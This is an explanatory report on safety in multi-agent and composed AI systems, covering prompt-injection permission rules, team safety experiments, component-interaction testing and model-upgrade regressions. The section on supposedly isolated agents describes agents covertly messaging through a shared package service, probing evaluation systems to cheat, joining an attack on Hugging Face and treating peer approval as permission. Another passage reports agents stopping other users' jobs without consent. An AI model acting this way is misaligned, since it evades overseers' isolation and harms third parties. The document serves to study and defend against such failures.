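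## Combining agents and permissions

In most pipelines an engineer sets the order of the steps, but agents choose many of their own actions. Each agent usually has a role, such as manager or coder, and sends messages to the others. Several agents may share files, a budget or a calendar, and some can send emails, spend money or change records. Anyone assembling such a system must therefore check what the agents' permissions allow in combination and how the agents behave as a group.

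### Three permissions that leak data together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three permissions that a single agent should not combine:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that strangers can write
- a way to send information outside

The danger comes from prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in the text it reads as if its user had given them. An agent can leak private data this way only if it has all three permissions, which let it read private data, read text written by strangers, and send data out. The leak therefore has an interaction order of three and is a practical example of the joint capabilities in Spera's theorem.

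One email tool can supply all three permissions, since it reads private messages, receives mail from strangers and sends replies, so counting tools is not a reliable way to find the combination. Willison notes that companies have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do this for a user who combines tools from several makers.

Filters that try to recognise malicious text don't solve the problem either. Willison criticises products that claim to stop 95% of attacks. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed about 64% of the time.

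### Rules for keeping the permissions apart

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. Meta defines the third property more broadly than Willison does, so that it also covers changing things, such as making a payment. An email assistant could follow the rule in three ways:

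| What the design restricts | How the assistant works |
|---|---|
| Untrusted text | It reads only mail from trusted senders |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without real data |
| Outside action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft |

Meta warns that a user may approve a draft without reading it, and that the rule doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or spam.

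The rule also needs care when a system has several agents. Suppose one agent reads public web pages and writes summaries, and another can see customer records and send emails. Neither has all three properties, but if the second agent reads the summaries, a stranger's instructions can reach it through the first. The assembler therefore has to treat a summary of untrusted text as untrusted.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives a stricter principle, that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to varying degrees. In one, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry can't add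 a recipient or a new action, though it can still change what the email says. In another, a model without tools reads each untrusted file and can return only a yes or a no. Agents built on these designs can't take on arbitrary tasks, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that the system mark sensitive data when an agent reads it and block any tool call that would send it to an unauthorised destination. The marks have to last from one session to the next, because an agent might save a password in its notes today and use the notes tomorrow.

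These rules limit the harm an agent can do even when its model misbehaves. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* suggests that tool access and delegated authority often predict risk better than a model's size. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners accordingly advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and strictly control agents' privileges.

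### Teams working towards one goal

Even without an attacker, agents can be less safe in a team than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five Claude models. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

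No program could treat every patient with sepsis and stay within budget, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed only 14 treatments. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model and couldn't message each other.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. When agents instead built a program to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team that behaves well on one task may therefore behave badly on another.

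These figures don't show how common such gaps are. Srinivasan and colleagues chose the two tasks because Shen, Zhu and colleagues had already found a gap in them (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026).

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used a language model to check the record of every run for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did these things less often than single agents. On the sepsis task, accounting for the three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9.

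They also tried to change how the teams worked. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

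The safety lead was a coder with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead tested the program and fixed problems more often. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the system's safety did not eliminate the difference, which suggests that naming one agent and giving it the authority to act matters.

The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, seems to have helped in a different way. It barely changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious when writing their own parts. This would explain why the lead and the document worked best together.

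A group chat lets agents report a problem but doesn't settle who must fix it. On the sepsis task, it raised the Mythos Preview team's score by 54 points and lowered the Opus 4.6 team's by 3. Reviews by fellow coders, the manager or separate reviewers were also unreliable, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. One possible reason is that each review covered only one coder's submission, so nobody was responsible for the finished program even after all eight submissions were approved.

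The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is much weaker on the news task, where the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage and the safety lead alone hardly helped. Even on the sepsis task, the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so they can't be sure how much of the gap the behaviours caused. A higher safety score also isn't always better, because a program that treats every patient catches every case but also treats everyone who doesn't have sepsis.

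In a third test, teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical consulting proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. The difference between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models. All the models came from Anthropic, so the remedies need testing on other companies' models.

### One agent for each user

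A team can also do badly when its members have no common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied people who share a resource but each have their own agent. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with agents that could message each other:

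| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a clinic calendar, with facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

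The fourth setting was a group order or booking in which one user had a particular request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. In the budget setting, many agents never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

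In the clinic, the agents often had the information but didn't act on it. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team missed an urgent patient whose facts had arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew all the facts by the end. Agents often booked a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. When Paliskara and colleagues instructed the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's rate was 84.3%, but they tested these instructions only on teams, so a coordinator with the same instructions might have improved too.

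Group orders failed partly because of timing. In at least 94% of completed runs, the user's request reached the inbox of the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47–67% of them. Letting only a lead agent place the order helped no more than rerunning the failed cases. A check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

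Replacing the team with a coordinator would avoid some of these failures, but the coordinator would see every user's private information. If it also reads strangers' messages and can send its own, a single prompt injection could expose everyone's data. A safety lead with permission to change every file creates a similar risk. An assembler who gives one agent more responsibility therefore has to recheck that agent's permissions.

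### Is the pattern of interaction what matters most?

The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, claims that safety depends on how agents are connected, not on the models' size or alignment (how well training has taught them to behave as intended). Its experiments used 5,760 invented credit applications. Four agents, acting as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, either decided in a chain, in all 24 possible orders, or voted separately before a judge made the final decision.

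The order of the agents in the chain changed the results considerably. With a model of 3 billion weights, approval rates ranged from 67% to over 95%. The paper gives a range of 14 percentage points for models with 70 billion weights, but elsewhere it gives 59 points for small models and at least 21 for large ones. Under either set of figures, the larger models were less sensitive to order, although Bajaj and colleagues say the effect grows with size. The last agent made the decision, so changing the order also changed which role decided.

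The paper also reports information cascades, in which later agents adopt an early judgement even if it is wrong. Agents using the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while agents using large models agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. But agreement alone doesn't show that agents copied each other, since models' errors are correlated even when the models work separately. To detect copying, the researchers would need to compare the agents' answers in the chain with the answers the same agents give independently.

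A third problem, called functional collapse in the paper, occurs when a system looks fair only because it treats nearly everyone alike. With separate votes and a judge, the small model approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and 100% of the rest. The 70-billion-weight model still distinguished between the groups, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. Bajaj and colleagues attribute the collapse to the small model's limited ability, which contradicts their claim that size doesn't matter.

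The experiments on teams partly support the claim. Srinivasan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in safety scores was explained by the choice of model and by the arrangement of agents. On the sepsis task, the model explained 5% and the arrangement another 16%. On the news task, the model explained 24% and the arrangement another 6%. These shares depend on which models and arrangements the researchers included, but they give no reason to think that one factor always matters more.

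The remedies don't fit the claim well either. Adding a safety lead worked mainly because it changed one agent's instructions and authority, while the group chat, which gave the coders a new way to communicate, was less reliable. In the clinic, new instructions helped the team recover without changing who could talk to whom. Bajaj and colleagues treat role instructions as a property of the agents and kept them fixed. The check on unread messages is better evidence for their view, because it changed when agents could act on each other's information.

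Different models can also behave very differently in the same arrangement. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A safety assessment therefore has to cover the specific models in the arrangement where they will work.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

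Agents can be connected in ways their designers didn't intend. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. They could all install software through the same internal package service, which didn't separate users' activity. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

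Permission to install software gave the agents a way to communicate, because each could leave traces in the installation service that others could read. An assessor who considers only one agent could miss this, since the permission may look harmless. The service could also reach the internet to download software, and agents found ways to use that connection for other purposes. Together, the agents did things that METR thinks even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

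The incident was partly a coherence failure, but it also involved inherited faults. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The agents also kept trying when a task seemed impossible. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had solved. Tests of single agents could have revealed the cheating and the persistence, but not what hundreds of agents would do once they could share discoveries.

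The agents also treated each other's messages as permission. One agent recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted an approval. Other agents refused to take part. In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, coders ignored problems because they kept too strictly to their assigned tasks. A general instruction to show more initiative might have helped those coders, but it could make agents like those at OpenAI more dangerous. Giving one named agent a defined responsibility is safer, provided the other agents can verify who has it.

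OpenAI had already missed a chance to close the channel. An internal team noticed some of the messages in late May, but the people who responded to an outage in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the package service, which erased the messages but left the agents able to write where others could read, and restarted the evaluations. An agent set up a new message board on 8 July.

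OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation and more monitoring. It also found that the model's tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which the evaluation had not used. An assessor still shouldn't assume that agents are isolated. For any agents that are supposed to work separately, the assessor should list every service they share, including caches, logs and memory stores, and check whether anything one agent writes there can reach another.

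## Testing combinations of components

A list of the services that agents share shows where one agent could affect another, but teams have to run the agents together to find out whether it does. They also have to test the prompts, tools and memory inside a single agent together. Most teams don't have the resources to run every combination, so they need a way to decide which ones to run and how often. They also need a test that distinguishes coherence failures from inherited faults.

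### Four runs for two components

To test components A and B on a request, a team runs the system four times: with neither component, with A alone, with B alone, and with both. Statisticians call this a factorial design. The request, the model and everything else stay the same. If the system can't run without a component, the team uses that component's previous version instead of removing it. The team counts a coherence failure only if the run with both components is unsafe and the other three are safe. If the run with A alone is unsafe, the fault is inherited from A.

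Including a run with neither component can change the conclusion. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install in an agent. They asked six models to download a program and run it. The models agreed in 11 of 18 trials when they had two skills that together supplied the necessary abilities, in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair of skills, and in 17 of 18 with no skills at all. The first pair therefore didn't make the models more willing, although its result would look like a coherence failure without the other two for comparison.

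Added text can also change a model's behaviour, whatever the text is about. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests, with and without skills written for harmless tasks. On average, agents took an unsafe action in 43.1% of runs without skills and 53.4% with relevant skills. With neutral text of the same length as the skills, the rate was 39.1%. The content of the skills therefore seems to have raised the rate by about 14 percentage points, rather than the 10 found by comparing runs with and without skills. A team testing a new prompt or memory entry can add a run with neutral text in its place.

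The team also has to decide in advance what counts as unsafe. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared individual runs, they found 50 that went from safe to unsafe once the agent had skills. In 24 of those, the agent did something forbidden but never finished the harmful task, so a test that counted only finished tasks would have missed nearly half of the new violations.

### Eight runs for three components

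Testing every combination of three components takes eight runs: one with none of them, three with one, three with two, and one with all three. A failure has order three only if it appears in the run with all three components and the other seven runs are safe. Each further component doubles the number of runs, so ten components require 1,024.

If the team measures a success rate instead of a single safe or unsafe result, the same runs show how much two components affect each other:

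interaction = (both) − (A alone) − (B alone) + (neither).

The interaction is zero if the separate effects add up. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes a learning agent with two feedback channels, one for stored facts and one for skills. Out of 600 tasks, the agent completed 358 with neither channel, 362 with the facts channel, 343 with the skills channel and 379 with both. The interaction is (379 − 343 − 362 + 358)/600, or 5.3 percentage points. A team that tested the skills channel alone would have rejected it, although it helped when the facts channel was also on.

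Interactions can also be negative. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that translated 400 theorems into the computer-checkable language Lean, using all eight combinations of three tools and the same general instructions throughout. With only a specialised translation model, the agent translated 24.5% of the theorems faithfully. Adding a search tool raised this to 36.0%, and adding feedback from the Lean compiler instead raised it to 58.75%. With all three tools it was 60.5%, slightly less than the 61.25% with compiler feedback alone. Search therefore added 11.5 percentage points to the translation model without compiler feedback, but only 1.75 with it. A developer who removed search from the full system would conclude that it hardly matters, which would be wrong for a system without compiler feedback.

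### Agent updates that failed only together

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper includes the example of Bob's bank account, used the factorial design to look for coherence failures in agents that revise themselves. They put updates from four published methods into one harness: ReasoningBank for memory, GEPA for prompts, Voyager for skills and Alita for tools. All the agents used the model Qwen3-32B. Nobody wrote an update to cause harm, and the tests included no prompt injection.

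Each test applied two updates, each to a different component, and gave the agent one request. A pair of updates was eligible if the original agent behaved safely and each update alone left it safe and able to do the task. For each suspected failure, the researchers examined the agent's tool calls and their effects for evidence that the behaviour depended on both updates.

| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible pairs | Failed together | Share of eligible pairs |
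|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

They then tested three updates at a time, counting a triple as eligible only if all seven smaller combinations (no updates, each update alone, and each pair) were safe and useful. On AgentDojo, 15 of 138 eligible triples failed (10.9%), and on Agent Security Bench, 3 of 578 failed (0.5%). Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible triples, too few for a useful test.

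The rates differ so much partly because of how the researchers built the pairs. The AgentDojo tests paired one new tool with one memory update and nine prompt updates, then tried each of the ten pairs on 60 versions of a request to calculate a refund. Updates that all relate to the same task have many chances to interact. A single bad pair could have caused all 22 failures, and the paper doesn't report how they were distributed among the pairs.

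Agent Security Bench covers ten occupations, including finance, law and medicine. The agents learned their updates on one task and then faced a different task in the same occupation, where the updates were probably less relevant. The researchers had also removed tasks that might authorise the new tool and rejected 61 of 235 sets of updates in an earlier screening. After that screening, 91% of the pairs were eligible, compared with 26% on AgentDojo and 6% on Agent-SafetyBench.

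Counting only eligible pairs makes the failure rates look further apart than they do across all pairs tested, where they are 3.7%, 1.1% and 1.4%. The rate among eligible pairs is still the right figure for an assessor who wants to know how often two updates fail together after each has passed its own test. But 2 failures among 11 pairs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems.

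The filter also can't remove failures that happen by chance. Suppose an agent does something unsafe in 5% of runs, whatever updates it has. About 86% of pairs would pass the first three runs (0.95³ ≈ 0.86), and 5% of those would then fail the fourth and look like coherence failures. Examining the tool calls helps rule this out, but the paper reports no repeated runs. On Agent Security Bench, the failure seems to be a call to the new tool, which the agent has in only one of the three control runs. Only that run could show that the agent might have called the tool anyway. Repeating all four runs for each of the 43 failed pairs would show how many of the failures depend on the combination.

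### How many combinations to test

Suppose an agent has ten stored versions each of its memory, prompts and tools. There are 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 ways to combine two versions of different types and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to combine three, for a total of 1,300. A new memory version adds 120 more, because it can be combined with any of the 20 prompt and tool versions or any of the 100 pairs of a prompt and a tool. Testing all 1,300 combinations on 60 requests would take 78,000 runs, not counting combinations within one type, such as two memory entries.

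A team can test a random sample instead. If a share p of eligible pairs fail, the chance that n random pairs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the team needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate | Eligible combinations needed |
|---|---|
| 14% (pairs on AgentDojo) | 20 |
| 1.53% (pairs on Agent Security Bench) | 195 |
| 0.52% (triples on Agent Security Bench) | 576 |

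A team needs several times as many runs as eligible pairs. At Agent Security Bench's eligibility rate, it would have to try about 214 pairs to get 195 eligible ones, which takes about 850 runs at four runs per pair. On AgentDojo, where most pairs are ineligible, getting 20 eligible pairs would take about 300 runs. Reusing control runs can reduce the total. For example, testing all 100 pairs of ten memory states and ten tools on one request takes 1 + 10 + 10 + 100 = 121 runs instead of 400.

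If 195 random pairs all pass, the team can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 1.5%, which could still mean about 150 failures among 10,000 possible pairs. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the team instead tested the same two updates on 195 requests, it would learn a lot about that pair but almost nothing about the others.

A team that mainly wants to find failures can start with the most suspicious pairs. Wang and colleagues scanned public skills for risky abilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet. The 651 skills that passed this scan individually form 211,575 pairs, and in 22% of them the two skills together had a forbidden combination of abilities. Based on a human reviewer's check of 200 of the scanner's matches, an estimated 18% of all matches are real risks. The scan is therefore a low-effort way to choose pairs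 for testing. Pairs chosen this way will probably fail more often than pairs overall, so the team still needs a random sample to estimate the overall failure rate.

### Covering arrays

One run can test many pairs at once if several components are switched on together. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of a chosen number of settings appears at least once. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from NIST, give this array for three switches:

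| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, so four tests cover every pair. But A, B and C are never all on, so these tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are on.

The savings grow quickly with the number of switches. With ten switches, an array can cover every combination of settings for any three of them in 13 tests, while testing all combinations of the ten takes 1,024. With 34 switches, the array takes 33 tests instead of about 17 billion. In general, the number of tests is proportional to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of components, v is the number of settings for each, and t is the number of settings that must appear together.

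Covering arrays therefore work well for many components with few settings each, and badly for a few components with many versions. In the example with ten states of each of three types, each type has 11 settings, including "absent". Covering every pair of settings takes at least 11 × 11 = 121 tests, and covering every triple takes all 1,331 configurations. If each of the 30 states could be switched on or off independently, as separate memory entries and tools often can, 33 tests would cover every triple.

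A failed test doesn't show which components caused the failure. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) points out that an ordinary covering array guarantees that a faulty combination will appear in some test, but not that the results will identify it. If 17 updates were active when an agent made a forbidden payment, the team can remove them one at a time and repeat the test to find which ones caused the payment.

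A component may hide a failure caused by others. Suppose updates A and B together let an agent make forbidden payments, and a filter blocks them. The failure then appears only when A and B are on and the filter is off. A test array that covers every pair of settings might turn A and B on together only when the filter is also on, whereas an array that covers every combination of three settings must include the failing case.

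### How many factors software failures involve

A team needs to know how many factors a typical failure involves before it can decide whether to test pairs, triples or larger combinations. Kuhn and colleagues collected figures for several kinds of software. The table shows the share of failures that a given number of variables or fewer could trigger.

| Variables | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
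|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

Testing every pair would have missed between 3% and 38% of these failures. None involved more than six variables, so NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six when a system needs high assurance. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

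Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures usually involve few variables because the branch conditions in program code do too. A branch condition, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", determines which code runs next. Of 7,685 branch conditions in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on three or fewer.

This explanation applies to an agent's permissions, which are conditions in ordinary code, but not to the language model, whose next action may depend on anything in its context. The results for agent updates also give some reason to doubt that larger combinations matter less. If the failure rates from Agent Security Bench applied to the example with 1,300 combinations, about 5 of the 300 pairs and 5 of the 1,000 triples would fail, compared with about 42 pairs and 109 triples at AgentDojo's rates. These figures are rough because they treat every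 combination as eligible and come from a small set of updates, with only nine distinct triples on AgentDojo. Still, a team relying on NIST's findings would expect far fewer failures from triples than from pairs. Zhang and colleagues didn't test combinations of four.

Research on combinatorial testing for AI has mostly examined combinations of input conditions rather than combinations of components. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES* project, for example, measures whether tests cover enough combinations of conditions such as rain, fog and pedestrians for a self-driving car. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier work on neural networks used combinations to make test inputs more varied, not to predict how the combined factors affect the model.

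### When the same test gives different results

A covering array also normally assumes that a test gives the same result every time. Agents' results vary between runs, even at temperature 0, which should make a model always choose its most probable next token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran Qwen3-32B, the model from the study of agent updates, ten times on 500 programming tasks at this setting. In one of their two agent set-ups, it solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run.

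Results on individual test cases can vary much more between runs than the average score does. In *AgentLens* (2026), the average scores from five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

A single passing run is weak evidence that a combination is safe. If two updates together cause a failure in 30% of runs, one run will miss it 70% of the time, and a team needs nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating a 33-test array nine times takes 297 runs. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) instead describes how to build arrays in which each combination appears in several different tests.

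The team also needs to repeat the control runs. To show with 95% confidence that an update alone causes unsafe behaviour in less than 5% of runs, it needs 59 safe runs in a row. If an update sometimes fails by itself, the team must also estimate how often the pair would fail without any interaction. Two updates that each independently cause a failure in 10% of runs would together produce at least one failure in 19% of runs (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). Only a rate clearly above 19% would suggest that the interaction between them causes additional failures.

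Counting changes in both directions helps show how much of the difference could be chance. In the comparison by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, adding skills made 50 of 151 safe runs unsafe, but made 11 of 165 unsafe runs safe. On AgentHarm, one of the three benchmarks, 14 runs became unsafe and 6 became safe. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The evidence that skills cause harm is much stronger on SafeAgentBench, where 28 runs became unsafe and 5 became safe.

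### Checking combinations while the agent runs

Even a careful test beforehand can miss a failure that only a later request triggers, so Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that checks combinations during use:

1. It keeps a map of component states that have worked together or plausibly could, in groups of two or more.
2. When an update adds a state, the monitor searches the nearby part of the map and proposes new groups. A small language model removes the implausible ones.
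3. During a task, it records which states are active. Once every state in a group is active for the same decision, a safety checker examines the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

The table shows how many coherence failures remained with the monitor, with checking every action, and with SHE, a published method that retests the whole agent when an update arrives.

| Method | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | Agent Security Bench | Actions checked | Added time per task |
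|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 22 of 157 | 2 of 11 | 19 of 1,243 | None | None |
| Retest at each update | 6 of 157 | 1 of 11 | 5 of 1,243 | None | 77–138 s |
| Check every action | 1 of 157 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 1,243 | 100% | 81–140 s |
| Monitor | 2 of 157 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1,243 | 20–34% | 20–33 s |

The monitor left failures in at most 1.27% of eligible pairs and took about a quarter of the time needed to check every action, but it can miss any combination that isn't on its map. On AgentDojo, searching a wider part of the map raised the share of actions checked from 34% to 48% but didn't prevent either of the two remaining failures.

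The safety checker also used each benchmark's own definition of a violation, an advantage many companies won't have. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the monitor checks at the right moments, not that it can recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm.

Zhang and colleagues also don't establish how much useful work the monitor prevents. With the monitor, agents completed the task in 55–63% of eligible pairs, at least as often as when a checker examined every action. But they give no figure for agents without protection and don't report how often the monitor blocked a safe action. A team would have to measure both on its own tasks, since an agent that often stops halfway through a payment or file transfer can cause new problems.

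## Changing one component of a running system

A system that has passed all its tests soon contains new parts that those tests didn't cover. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) comes from a company that sells more than a dozen products that use language models. It has to move them to new models roughly every 12 months because providers retire the old ones. Teams also choose to replace prompts, tools and search indexes, usually to improve the system, but a part that does better in its own tests can make the whole system worse.

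### How a better part can do harm

Engineers tune the rest of a system to the parts they already have. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex has separate prompts for different models, and that OpenCode gives GPT models a different file-editing format from other models. If an engineer replaces only the model, the new model gets instructions written for the old one. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) had the same problem without changing anything themselves, because the provider had updated the model.

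A prompt written for one model doesn't always make another perform worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that giving models prompts optimised for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average compared with the recipient's usual prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers helped and 16 hurt.

The dependence can be much stronger when developers have trained a model inside one harness. *DCAS* (2026) tested four fine-tuned coding models in four harnesses, and every model did worse in at least one harness it hadn't been trained with. One model scored 50.8% in Claude Code and 15.6% in a simpler harness. The base models' scores varied less across harnesses, so the fine-tuning probably created the dependence.

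Adding a part can also do harm. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) kept the model fixed and expanded the harness around it. Performance on earlier tasks fell by up to 5.3% with more tools, up to 4.0% with more skills, and up to 34.7% with more agents to which the model could delegate work. Some replacements, however, have little effect on the rest of the system. In BAR, a better code expert left the other skills nearly unchanged.

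### Counting the cases that got worse

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a team runs both versions on 1,000 cases. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 30 of the old successes now fail:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

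*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip this way, which is 30/1,000, or 3.0%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases the old version got right instead, which gives 30/900, or 3.3%. The two rates differ much more when the old version was often wrong, so a team should check which definition a paper uses. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also suggests dividing by the number of errors the new version makes. Here that gives 30/80, so 37.5% of the new version's errors are ones the old version didn't make.

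The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 80. They also give every case equal weight. If the 30 negative flips are on dangerous requests that the old version refused, the 50 new successes may not make up for them.

### What recent model upgrades broke

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured regressions in three successive OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times and changing only the model's name in the requests. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was unlikely to explain the change.

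| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

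Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong, so the rates would probably be lower on easier tasks. Most of these regressions are also faults in the new model itself, so testing it alone, question by question, could reveal them.

In the last row, where the scoring allowed small departures in format, the average fell by only 0.04 points instead of 3.9. A person reading the answers would hardly notice a change, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often.

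Token use can also change unevenly across requests. On the same test, the median request used 13% more tokens with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, but the request at the 95th percentile used 68% more. A budget based on typical use would not account for the larger increase.

Running each question only once would have been a poor way to find reliable regressions. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per question at random from each model, they saw 175 changes from right to wrong across all their comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and the method missed another 115.

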